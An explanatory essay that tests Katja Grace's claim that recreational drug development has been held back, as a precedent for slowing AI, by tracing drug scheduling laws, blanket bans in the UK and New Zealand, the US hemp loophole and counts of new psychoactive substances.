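# Recreational drug development as a case of technological restraint, and what it shows about slowing AI

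## What is the claim about recreational drugs, and what is it meant to show about AI?

A recreational drug is a substance people take for its effect on mood, perception or alertness, not to treat an illness. Examples include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, cannabis, LSD and MDMA. Chemists could make many more, but few companies openly try to design, test and sell better intoxicants, as they do with painkillers or sweeteners. Most countries also punish people who make or sell drugs they have banned.

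The link to artificial intelligence comes from Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. According to a 2025 post on the AI Impacts blog, she has led its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large poll of AI researchers, four times. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Grace argued that people who fear the technology should at least consider slowing it down. She lists valuable technologies that the world seems to have held back, and the seventh is "Recreational drug development".

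### The argument behind the list

Grace was writing for people who thought advanced AI might kill everyone. She saw plenty of enthusiasm among them for designing a safe superhuman machine, but very little for stopping anyone from building a dangerous one. She suspected that many of them considered slowing a technology radical and unheard-of because they saw technological progress as inevitable.

She connects that picture with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Bostrom also describes a blunter version, in which scientists tell a policymaker that there is no point cutting funds for a risky field because somebody, somewhere, will do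 the work anyway. Grace thinks Bostrom rejects this version, and it is the one she is really arguing against. The conjecture itself sets no dates, so a technology that arrives fifty years late doesn't contradict it.

Grace begins her reply by observing that the world leaves most possible technologies alone. Many are worthless, and nobody needs a treaty to prevent them. She counts an AI that would probably destroy its makers among the worthless ones, at least for anyone who believes in the danger. But developers may not believe in it, or may expect years of profit and scientific glory before any harm arrives. They would still be tempted to build it, so the neglect of worthless technologies doesn't show that they would hold back. Grace therefore needs examples of technologies that would have been valuable but that people neglected anyway.

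The list is supposed to supply them. A technology qualifies if it has substantial economic value and if, because of concern about safety or ethics, its "research progress or uptake appears to be drastically slower than it could be". Grace says she would "guess" that the items on the list meet this standard. They include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning, genetically modified food and a good deal of medical research. She gives evidence for some of them. Under medical research, she writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

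She adds a case of delay that nobody intended. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing around 300,000 Americans a year. She reasons that if something so valuable could go undeveloped for eleven years, the economic forces that push technology forward must be weaker than people commonly think, and human choices must matter more.

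So slowing AI would have precedents. Grace uses "slowing" to include reducing the overall speed of development, shifting effort from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until developers can be confident they are safe. In 2022, she could "go either way" on whether any near-term effort to slow AI was a good idea, but leaned tentatively towards yes. She mainly wanted people to think about it.

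One solid case of a valuable technology being held back for ethical reasons would show that such restraint happens, so Grace's argument could survive without the drug example if another, such as nuclear power, held up. But Grace also draws broader lessons from history. She thinks that countries with quite different cultures have often converged on similar caution, that regulation or public distaste often delays a technology by much more than a year or two, and that clumsy rules are good enough to slow a broad area of activity, since it takes less understanding to obstruct something than to make it run well. Recreational drugs would illustrate these lessons unusually well if the case held up, because drug prohibition is close to worldwide, has lasted for generations and is famously blunt.

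### An item without a file

Grace gives no evidence for the drug item. She does not estimate its value, name a country or period, or say who gave up what. In a note, she credits "some inspiration" for the list to three sources: a spreadsheet by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay on the same subject, *Paths Untaken*, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. *Paths Untaken* describes a surprising range of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even when many at the time thought them inevitable. Grace does not say whether the drug item came from any of these sources.

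These sources are useful for brainstorming but are weak evidence that something happened. Maas says his longlist, which appears to be the spreadsheet in question, has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis.

AI Impacts set out to do some of that analysis in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases and examines how much value people gave up in each and what caused them to resist. The results go into a public wiki page, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which the organisation last changed in October 2023. By then it had investigated three cases: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test whether a vaccine works. The page lists recreational drug development among plausible cases "that we have not investigated".

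| Case | Who held back | Value given up | Period | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Global organisations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | From 1974 or 2006 | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | From 1964, 1987 or 2011 | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, "warning shots" |
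| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 | From 1974 | "Asymmetric justice" for review boards |
| Recreational drugs | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The figures and explanations for the investigated cases are specific enough to dispute, although each figure is a range spanning a factor of ten. "Asymmetric justice", for example, means that a review board is blamed if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not for the patients whom a blocked trial would have saved. AI Impacts gives no comparable figures or explanations for recreational drugs.

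### Is it the right kind of case?

AI Impacts defines a resisted technological temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. Recreational drugs may not fit this definition. A chemist who drops an idea for a new stimulant because strangers might become addicted has resisted a temptation in this sense. But if she drops it because she might go to prison, the harm she fears is her own, so her restraint does not count. Where the law is strict, fear of punishment could easily account for most of the restraint.

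A strict reading, on which the case might fail at the level of the chemist or her employer, seems too strict for the project's purposes. The project's guiding question is when "forces motivated by uninternalized downsides" can overcome large incentives, and those downsides include risks that the decision-maker does not believe in. A criminal law can be such a force if legislators passed it to protect other people, even when everyone who obeys it is thinking only of the penalty. The investigated cases need the same latitude, because a drug company that wants to run a challenge trial but cannot get a review board's permission has shown no scruples of its own.

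The more natural actor is therefore the state, which gives up tax revenue and a legal industry to spare people from addiction and overdose. Recreational drugs fit fairly well as a case of restraint by the state. But because this restraint relies on prosecution, the case is evidence about governments' power over developers and tells us very little about whether developers will restrain themselves.

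### The list returns in 2026

Grace used the list again in early April 2026, with the drug item unchanged, in *We can prevent progress! Conceptual clarity, and inspiration from the FDA* (Grace, 2026), a reply to people who say that nobody can prevent progress. She first objects that the word "progress" conflates an increase in knowledge and tools with an improvement in people's lives. Then she asks whether anyone doubts that the FDA slows the pharmaceutical industry. She suggests that people may overlook the example because they have never known the industry to work any other way, or may think it doesn't count because the agency aims for safety and the delay is a side effect. In the latter case, she answers, the same arrangement "would also do for AI".

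She reprints the nine items with the same wording as in 2022 but introduces them with a stronger claim. In 2022 she described them as technologies whose progress or uptake looked drastically slower than it could be. She now describes them as "slowed down to something more like a halt", but offers no new evidence of this for recreational drugs. She does not need the stronger claim, because if her opponents mean only that nobody can stop a technology completely, she writes, then slowing it a lot would generally be enough.

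Less than a week before the post, on 2 April, Grace (2026) argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that if many people are rushing to build AI, that does not show that rushing is in their interest, just as wooden horses would not be shown to hold treasure if people in several cities dragged them through their gates. Across the two posts, she argues that the incentive to build AI may be weaker than it looks, and that people have resisted strong incentives before.

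The practical debate has changed a lot since 2022. By September 2026, the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. But people still disagree about whether to stop entirely. At the end of November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this passage and disagrees, favouring a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. Grace has also become firmer, writing that November in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding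 too much regulation. Historical cases can help assess whether a pause is feasible, but they are much less relevant to whether it is desirable.

### What would have to be true

Three words leave a lot open, and the claim behind them has several parts that could be true or false separately.

Recreational drugs count as a case of restraint under Grace's standard only if the drugs given up would have had economic value. People spend heavily on alcohol, nicotine and caffeine, so a drug that gave the pleasures of drinking without the hangover or the liver disease would presumably find buyers. It could have economic value even if it did more harm than good overall. But demand for such a drug does not prove that anyone could have made it.

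For this to be a case of restraint, development must also have gone more slowly than it would have otherwise, and nobody can observe what would have happened under different drug laws. A shortage of new legal intoxicants would count as restraint only if it came from prohibition. It might also come from biology, if it is hard to make a molecule that gives pleasure without dependence, or from competition with alcohol, which is cheap, familiar and already legal.

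For the example to work, law and social norms must have caused any slowdown, and the concerns behind them must have been about safety or ethics. Grace's standard is fairly generous on the second point, since moral disapproval of intoxication would count as an ethical concern. The effects of law and stigma are harder to separate. A company might avoid the field because the product would be illegal, because proving it safe would cost too much, or because its investors and scientists would find the work embarrassing. Each of these reasons has a different counterpart in AI policy.

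"Development" could also mean several things: discovering new compounds, turning a compound into a safer product with a known dose and a record of trials, or making and selling drugs. A single law can slow one of these and encourage another. A ban on one named molecule may end careful testing of it while giving illegal sellers a reason to look for a closely related molecule that the ban does not cover.

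It therefore helps to separate authorised from clandestine development. Authorised development is the research and product design that lawful companies or laboratories do openly, and it is scarce. Clandestine developers find, make and sell new substances outside the law or in its gaps, and they have kept bringing new ones to market despite the bans. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation crushes such a cluster, the industry typically does not just move to another country. That may well be true of authorised drug development, but clandestine chemists are less tied to a place, and a new ban can prompt them to change products.

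Officials call what these chemists sell "new psychoactive substances", meaning drugs that are new to the market and that the United Nations drug treaties did not control when the drugs appeared. Even a compound that a pharmaceutical company described and abandoned decades ago qualifies once someone starts selling it, so a count of new substances can include newly invented compounds, old ones found in journals, or both.

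## How do drug laws reach substances that do not exist yet?

Legislators began by listing drugs by name. As chemists found ways around the lists, legislators extended the law to substances that resemble a listed drug, then to whole chemical families, and in a few countries to almost anything that affects the mind. A hypothetical example shows what each step changes. A firm has designed a new stimulant that keeps people alert and cheerful for an evening. Its chemists have made only a few grams, and nobody has ever sold it. An investor wants to know whether it could ever be sold legally.

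### Lists of named substances

International drug control rests mainly on two United Nations treaties, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971. Both list the substances they control in schedules. The World Health Organization recommends additions, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on them, and member states must then write the result into their own law. In March 2026 the Commission added two nitazenes, which are synthetic opioids, and one synthetic cannabinoid, according to *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026), a notice from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The nitazene decisions took effect on 29 May, about eleven weeks after the vote, and the cannabinoid decision on 25 November, about eight months after it, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of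 two nitazenes enters into force* (2026).

In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical use and their potential for abuse and dependence. Congress can add a drug by statute, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add one by rule. The scheduling provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2011) requires officials to first ask the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation, and bars them from listing the drug if the department advises against it. They must also weigh eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology, its "history and current pattern of abuse", the scale of that abuse and the risk to public health.

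Officials can assess some of these factors only after people have started using a drug. Nobody has taken the firm's stimulant outside the laboratory, so officials have no pattern of abuse to study. A list lags behind new compounds largely because much of the evidence for listing a compound comes from people who have already taken it.

Temporary scheduling shortens the delay. If the DEA finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety", it can put a substance in Schedule I, the strictest category, after 30 days' notice and without the full evaluation. The order can last two years, or three in some circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service. In October 1987, the agency used this power against a street stimulant known as "Euphoria", as the Department of Justice recounted in a court brief. But officials still have to consider actual abuse and clandestine supply, so even this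 faster procedure generally starts after the drug is already being sold.

China has had to keep adding to its list of controlled drugs as new substances appear. UNODC's *Announcement to regulate fentanyl-related substances* includes notices adding 32 substances in 2018, 46 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 16 in 2026. Officials identified the latest 16 as liable to abuse in 2025, but the controls began only on 1 July 2026, Yang (2026) reported in *Nationwide campaign to curb youth drug abuse*. The total then stood at 412.

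If drug laws covered only listed substances, the firm could make and sell its stimulant until an authority listed it. The government would have to justify the listing, and a US prosecutor would then have to prove that a defendant knowingly dealt in a controlled substance.

However, an unlisted drug may still be illegal to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) explains that US food and drug law applies separately. That law defines drugs to include non-food products intended to affect how the body works, and it bars interstate sale of prescription drugs that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved. If the firm applied to have its drug approved as a medicine, health officials who saw a potential for abuse would have to inform the Attorney General. A law-abiding investor would therefore have little reason to fund a recreational version.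 A seller willing to break food and drug law could make money until the drug was listed and then switch to another molecule. Higher sales would give officials the evidence to list the drug sooner.

### Resemblance to a listed drug

In 1986 Congress tried to close the gap between a drug's first sale and its listing by passing the Federal Analogue Act. Under the Act, courts treat an unlisted "analogue" as a Schedule I drug if the person dealing in it intends it for human consumption. A substance meets the definition if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug, if its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug, or if a particular person represents or intends it to have such an effect.

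The clauses are joined by "or", so a similar effect might be enough on its own, and a strong stimulant could then be an analogue however original its chemistry. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a Supreme Court case whose opinions FindLaw reproduces, the government accepted a much narrower reading for the purposes of that case, under which it had to prove a similar structure as well as a similar actual, claimed or intended effect.

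The definition sets no threshold for "substantially similar" and prescribes no method of comparison. Two molecules can look alike on paper and act quite differently in the body, so competent chemists may disagree about whether they are similar enough, and a jury may have to decide.

Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video store with "bath salts", powders whose effects resembled those of cocaine or methamphetamine. The store paid $15 a gram and resold them for $30 to $70. McFadden compared his products to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labelled them "not for human consumption" or denied that they contained certain drugs or their analogues. The jury was instructed that it could convict him only if it found that he meant people to consume the powders, and it convicted him on all nine counts despite the labels.

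In McFadden's case, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove a defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can do this by showing either that he knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the specific analogue and the features that made it one, even if he had never heard of the Act. McFadden had argued that the statute would be unconstitutionally vague unless prosecutors always had to prove knowledge of those features. The Court found the text unambiguous and added that requiring proof of knowledge eases concerns about vagueness. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty jury instruction had affected the verdict.

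Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough when the drug is obscure. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

If the firm's stimulant closely resembles a listed drug, it is illegal from the moment the firm makes it for people to take. Prosecutors would have to prove the resemblance, the intended use and the firm's knowledge, and they would probably find much of their evidence in the firm's own research files. A street seller who never asked what was in the packet might be harder to convict. The investor cannot reliably find out in advance whether the molecule is similar enough to be illegal, because no official list settles the question. If a drug must have a similar structure to be illegal, the firm's best way to avoid the law is to design one that works like the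 listed drugs but has a different structure.

### Whole families

Generic control replaces the argument about resemblance with a written definition. Legislators describe a core structure and the variations they want to cover, and any compound that fits is illegal, even if nobody has made it yet. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (2026), a study of UK drug deaths, mentions PMMA, a stimulant covered by a British generic definition from 1977. The UN did not control PMMA until 2016.

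China has also banned fentanyl-related substances, synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes as classes, and on 1 October 2026 it added orphines, another family of synthetic opioids, according to Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026). Authorities often list individual substances first. China had listed seven nitazenes one by one before it banned the class, according to TalkingDrugs' *Will China's Nitazenes Ban Work?* That ban began on 1 July 2025, about six months after a similar one in the UK. By then the UN had recorded 30 different nitazenes, according to UNODC's *Announcement of class scheduling of 'nitazene' analogues* (2025).

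The United States did the same for fentanyl, and its experience shows why ordinary scheduling works poorly for drugs nobody has studied. In 2018 the DEA issued a temporary order covering fentanyl-related substances, a class that includes thousands of chemicals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the effects of many of them are unknown, which appears to have prevented the agency from making the order permanent by its usual procedure. Congress extended the order several times, then put the class in Schedule I by statute in July 2025. The government may publish a list of the chemicals covered, but a compound that fits the definition is illegal even if it is not listed.

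A definition based on chemical structure will catch some inactive chemicals and miss some dangerous ones. A law can instead define drugs by how they act in the body, as a bill introduced in 2019 would have done for the opioids it covered, but this kind of definition can also cover too much. Nutt (2015), in *Illegal Drugs Laws*, criticised a Maryland bill that would have outlawed any compound that bound at all to a cannabinoid receptor, whether the compound activated the receptor or blocked it. He objected that under such a rule "molecular entities that have yet to exist are deemed Schedule 1", even though no one can perfectly predict what a new structure will do.

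Under generic control, the firm can compare its molecule with the definition before making any. If the molecule fits, it is already illegal, so an investor should drop it. Prosecutors need a chemist to show that it fits, but they don't have to show that it is harmful or even works. If the molecule falls outside every definition, it is no more restricted than any other unlisted drug until legislators write a definition that covers it. That gives clandestine chemists a reason to move to a new family. The study of UK deaths notes that other researchers have linked the spread of nitazenes in Britain partly to restrictions on fentanyl-type drugs and partly to a shortage of Afghan heroin. China banned orphines fifteen months after it banned nitazenes.

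### Anything psychoactive

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, covers any substance, whatever its chemistry, that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Producing, supplying or importing such a substance for people to consume for its effects is punishable by up to seven years in prison. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, food and medicines, as well as healthcare and research. Drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act stay under that law.

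This Act made the firm's stimulant illegal before anyone had thought of it. A prosecutor has to prove that the stimulant is psychoactive, using laboratory tests if the compound is new, but need not show that it resembles another drug or harms anyone. The firm may still study it or try to develop it as a medicine. But Britain offers no licence for a safer intoxicant, whereas New Zealand has an approval scheme for such products, at least in law. By late 2018 nobody had added to the Act's list of exemptions. An investor who wanted a lawful recreational market in Britain would need the government to change its policy.

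The UK Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sales had largely ended. Police reported that 31 "head shops", which sold drug paraphernalia and legal highs, had closed and 332 other retailers had stopped selling the drugs. Before the ban, investigators knew of 104 British websites selling them on the ordinary web. Of the sites that stayed open in Britain after the ban, only three were still active by August 2017, although another 17 had said they were moving to the EU.

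Use also fell. In the household survey for England and Wales, the share of adults aged 16 to 59 who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year dropped from 0.7% in 2015/16 to 0.4% in 2016/17, or from about 244,000 people to 143,000. Almost all of the fall was among people who also used other illegal drugs. The reviewers took this to mean that scarcity and higher prices mattered more than any new reluctance to break the law. The decline seems to have lasted, since DrugWise's *New psychoactive substances* reports 0.4% again for the year to June 2022. But the survey misses most homeless people and prisoners, and use in prisons continued or rose.

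Street dealers took over much of the remaining trade, especially in synthetic cannabinoids. The ministry concluded that the Act had not achieved its aim of ending the "cat and mouse" game between chemists and legislators. A British monitoring programme found eight substances new to the UK in 2016/17, the same number as the year before, though these counts are too small to be strong evidence. A Welsh drug-testing service identified 73 new psychoactive substances in the year after the ban, down from 128 in the year before it.

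The Beckley Foundation's *A Response to the Government Review of the Blindly Misinformed Psychoactive Substances*, by the drug-policy campaigner Amanda Feilding, argues that the Act merely displaced the market. The shift to street dealers supports this claim, but the government review could not establish how many users had switched to other drugs. Feilding also cites the 51 new substances detected in 2017 as proof that the ban had not stopped new drugs from emerging. That figure covers all of Europe and was down from 98 in 2015.

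### Who loses the reward?

The blanket ban removes almost all of a lawful firm's reward for developing a new intoxicant, because most of the return would come from selling it openly, under a brand, for years. In Britain that is a crime whatever the molecule, so a firm cannot avoid the ban through better chemistry. Generic bans have this effect only within the chemical families they describe. Listing and temporary scheduling reach products only after they appear, and the Analogue Act mostly adds legal risk for anyone whose product resembles an already controlled drug. In the US, it is largely food and drug law that closes the lawful market to drugs these measures have not reached.

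Clandestine suppliers lose much less. In one report the Home Office cites, the average price of stimulants in this market rose from £10 to £30 a gram over three years, so a dealer who stayed in business could still earn well. Supplying a new molecule also still brought a shorter prison term on average. In 2017, the average in England and Wales was 8 months for supplying a psychoactive substance, compared with 15 to 45 months for producing or supplying drugs under the Misuse of Drugs Act. And a British law does not stop a chemist abroad from designing drugs for sale in other countries.

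There is very little evidence that anyone manufactures these drugs in the UK, so the British ban mostly affected sellers. The 2026 study of UK deaths suggests that bans in the producing country matter more. It compared drugs found after death between 2007 and 2022 with the dates of British, Chinese and UN controls. Synthetic cannabinoids were detected 112 times in 2021, five years after the UK's blanket ban, and 14 times in 2022, after China had banned them as a class.

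The study included no formal statistical tests and could not establish the cause with certainty. The cannabinoid result rests on a single year of data after the ban, and some other drugs fit the pattern poorly. Four fentanyl-type opioids kept turning up for years after China listed them in 2015, while detections of some stimulants fell before China acted. Detections of 30 new stimulants dropped considerably after China listed them in October 2015, but the British ban followed only seven months later, so the effects of the two laws are hard to separate. Still, the cannabinoid figures are the best evidence here that a law can hurt clandestine developers as well as shopkeepers, and that law applied where the chemists were thought to work.

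## Has the development of new recreational drugs been held back?

New Zealand has come closest to testing whether lawful companies would develop new recreational drugs if they could sell them. From the early 2000s, its corner shops and liquor stores sold "party pills", herbal highs and later synthetic cannabis, all without illegal ingredients. In 2011, ministers gained the power to ban substances by temporary notice, and they banned 22 compounds in two years, but sellers could change their recipes faster than officials could classify drugs.

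### New Zealand's offer

New Zealand's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* reversed the burden of proof by banning psychoactive products until their makers show a regulator that they pose "no more than a low risk of harm". The regulator must approve a product once satisfied that it meets this standard. Most countries require similar approval before medicines can be sold, but the Act doesn't require makers to show that a product treats anything. The test is still strict because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks, so a drug that gave great pleasure at moderate risk would fail. Alcohol and tobacco would be very unlikely to pass, but they are exempt.

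The Act also gave developers a reason to invest by barring the regulator, for five years, from using one firm's confidential data to approve a rival's product. Brown (2014) reported for the New Zealand Drug Foundation that James Dunne, a lawyer who had acted for the industry, thought the first successful applicant would recover its costs "pretty quickly". Matt Bowden of Stargate, a legal-high company, told Brown that his firm had designed and tested hundreds of molecules, and that only a handful of others in the world were doing the same. He described most of his competitors as "essentially marketers" who relied on chemists in China. Bowden had a business to promote, but the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Interim product approvals* does list products containing compounds with Stargate's own code names. So at least one firm was openly designing new intoxicants when it could hope to sell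 them legally.

The detailed regulations were not ready when the Act began in July 2013, so officials let some existing products stay on sale under interim approvals. McClay (2014), the minister responsible, reported in *Five Harmful Psychoactive Products off Shelves* that by January 2014 the market had shrunk from 200–300 products in an estimated 3,000–4,000 outlets to 41 products in fewer than 170. Most of the 41 were synthetic cannabinoids, and none had passed the low-risk test. Dunne described the interim standard as roughly that nothing bad had happened in the three months before the Act. The few remaining shops drew customers, complaints from neighbours and television coverage. More than 40,000 people also signed a petition against testing the drugs on animals.

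On 6 May 2014 Parliament took the *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act 2014* through every stage in a single day. The Act revoked all interim approvals, ordered a recall and ruled out compensation. It also barred the regulator's expert committee from considering animal trials, except foreign trials suggesting that a product was too dangerous. Stewart Jessamine, a senior health official, told Brown that the regulator had started from the rules for over-the-counter medicines, and that some of the required tests had no validated alternative to animals. Approval therefore required animal evidence that the regulator was not allowed to consider.

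The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018) found no approved products and no applications to manufacture, wholesale or retail them. The ministry attributed this mainly to the rule on animal testing. Convictions under the Act rose from 7 in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and the number of people imprisoned rose from 1 to 43. The 2013 figures are a poor baseline because the Act was in force for less than half the year and some products were still legal. Customs and police seized synthetic cannabinoids 501 times in 2017, up from 206 in 2015, although the weight seized showed no clear trend. Coroners were investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to psychoactive substances.

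The rule on animal evidence was still in the Act in July 2026. The ministry's *Psychoactive substance licence applications* lists two universities and a forensic institute with licences to import and research psychoactive substances until May 2027, but no current applications to make or sell them.

The lack of applicants is weak evidence about what industry could do under a workable law. Developers could never submit a full application and expect a fair decision, because the regulations were unfinished before May 2014 and the test was nearly impossible to pass afterwards. New Zealand also has only about five million people, so even under a sensible test a company might have declined to pay for years of trials unless it expected larger countries to copy the law, as Bowden did.

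The case gives better evidence about political risk. Parliament passed the original Act with one vote against, then banned every legal product within ten months without paying compensation. Dunne warned that manufacturers would need convincing that a "moral panic" would not lead to a ban on a product they had proved to be low-risk. Investors elsewhere could reasonably have the same concern, so a legislature can discourage this kind of research even while its law formally encourages it.

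### Research, respectability and medicine

Drug laws usually exempt research, but licensing and supply rules can still make it very hard. From the 1950s to the mid-1960s, doctors published more than 1,000 clinical papers on LSD, covering about 40,000 patients. After governments banned the drug, clinical work on it almost stopped for decades. This is the clearest before-and-after contrast in the subject, but the United States also tightened its rules for all drug trials in 1962, which would have slowed some of the work anyway.

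In 2013 a British hospital could keep heroin without a special licence but needed one for psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. The licence took about a year to get and cost thousands of pounds, and only three hospitals had one. A researcher who wanted 100 doses for a trial was quoted at least £100,000. Bans on chemical families also hindered research. When Britain banned methoxetamine, a substitute for the anaesthetic ketamine, it also restricted related compounds, most of which had never been tested even on rodents. Some of them might have been safer than ketamine, which can badly damage the bladder in heavy users, but the ban made it much harder to find out.

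Much of this has since eased for psychedelics. In August 2026 researchers reported that a single dose of psilocybin had improved depression significantly more than a placebo in Britain's first publicly funded randomised trial of the drug (King's College London, *Promising results from first UK trial of psilocybin for depression*). In the United States, the FDA's *Psychedelic Drugs* (2026) says the agency supports the development of such drugs, and the DEA has proposed letting manufacturers produce more psilocybin in 2026 (Psychedelics Today, *Psychedelic News Briefing*, 2026).

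All of this work aims to develop treatments. A company that wants to sell psilocybin for recreation has no comparable route to approval. Part of the reason may be what the American psychiatrist Gerald Klerman called "pharmacological Calvinism" in 1972, the belief that if a drug makes people feel good, taking it must be wrong and they will somehow suffer for it. This attitude would help explain why universities and funders avoided even licensed research. But regulators also have a reason to treat medical and recreational use differently even without this belief. A severely depressed patient may gain enough from a drug to justify a risk that would be unreasonable for someone who is already well.

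David Nutt, the psychopharmacologist who criticised Maryland's cannabinoid bill, has spent years trying to develop an alcohol substitute, a molecule that acts on some of the same brain receptors and makes people sociable with less damage to the body. His company, GABA Labs, calls its candidate Alcarelle, but the product it brought to market is Sentia, a drink made from plant extracts. Britain's blanket ban exempts food, so a herbal drink is much easier to put on sale than a new synthetic intoxicant. But one small company's slow progress could equally be due to a lack of money or difficult pharmacology.

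### Would anyone have made them anyway?

Scientific difficulty is a plausible explanation for the slow development of new recreational drugs. Drug companies have repeatedly looked for molecules that keep a drug's desirable effect without its addictiveness, and they have often failed. Bayer began selling heroin in 1898 in the mistaken belief that people would not abuse it, according to *Novel Psychoactive Substances*. Chemists later developed synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants, as antidepressants and appetite suppressants, but the drugs' potential for abuse limited their medical use. What makes a drug enjoyable may be closely tied to what makes people take too much of it. If so, repealing every drug law would not quickly produce a harmless euphoriant.

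But difficulty alone can't explain why so few firms try. Companies spend heavily on Alzheimer's drugs, though most fail, because a success would be worth a great deal. A new recreational drug would only have to be somewhat better than alcohol, not harmless.

The effect of liability is harder to separate from that of prohibition. A company that openly sold a new intoxicant would face lawsuits over crashes, overdoses and dependence, and it could not rely on centuries of custom as a brewer can. This risk would deter a large pharmaceutical firm, which has other products to protect, more than a small company with little to lose.

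Competition from alcohol, nicotine and caffeine is the least convincing of the three explanations. It must make new drugs less profitable, but tobacco and vaping companies have put plenty of effort into new ways of taking nicotine, so an established habit doesn't stop product development when the drug is legal. The recent American trade in hemp products is a more direct test.

### The American hemp gap

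In the 2018 Farm Bill, Congress legalised hemp, defining it as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 is the most familiar form of THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. The limit makes sense for a plant, but a five-gram gummy could contain 15 milligrams of THC, enough to intoxicate many people, and still be legal hemp. Because the limit named only delta-9 THC, companies could also sell its close chemical relatives delta-8 and delta-10, as well as flower rich in THCA, which turns into THC when heated.

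Gummies, vapes and fizzy drinks spread to petrol stations and corner shops across the country. The US Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, says the market generates over $30 billion in revenue and supports more than 200,000 jobs (Reed, 2026, *THC ban takes effect in days*). The group gave those figures while arguing against a ban, so they may well be too high, but even a much smaller market would show that many people will buy a legal intoxicant when alcohol is sold alongside it.

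Congress voted to close the gap in November 2025, in the package that ended a government shutdown, and gave the industry a year. In September 2026 President Trump signed a one-month delay for most of the restrictions. One part still took effect on 12 November, when products containing cannabinoids that the cannabis plant cannot make lost their legal status as hemp. The rest, due on 11 December, will count all forms of THC towards the 0.3% limit and cap each finished container at 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds. A 5-milligram gummy would contain more than twelve times that amount. As of 4 December, two senators had just rewritten a bill to cancel the ban and regulate the products instead (Angell, 2026, *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations*).

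The hemp trade is good evidence that the law had been holding back the development of legal products, because sellers built a national market within a few years of getting a legal opening. But most of what they sold was THC in a new package or a closely related compound, so the trade is poor evidence that the law had been holding back important discoveries. Sellers did not have to prove that their products were safe, and they had little reason to fund long trials when a competitor could sell much the same thing and Congress could close the loophole at any time.

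New Zealand promised a reward for proving safety but made the proof practically impossible, while the United States let companies sell without any such proof. Neither country gave developers both a stable market and a safety test that a good product could pass, so it is still unclear whether that combination would produce better recreational drugs.

### The clandestine count

Clandestine developers have been far more productive, at least by number of chemicals. According to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026*, 755 new psychoactive substances were on the global market in 2024, 118 of them identified for the first time. UNODC (2026) announced that its early-warning system had received reports of 1,525 substances in all by August 2026, and that preliminary figures for 2025/6 already included 110 new ones.

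These figures count distinct chemicals, not sales, users or inventions. *Analyzing the Open/Deep Web to Better Understand the New/Novel Psychoactive Substances* explains that UNODC adds a substance only after someone has seized, analysed and reported it. A powder found once therefore counts as much as a drug that thousands of people take every week. The figure of 1,525 is also a running total, so it can never fall, even though the average new substance lasts less than two years in a national market.

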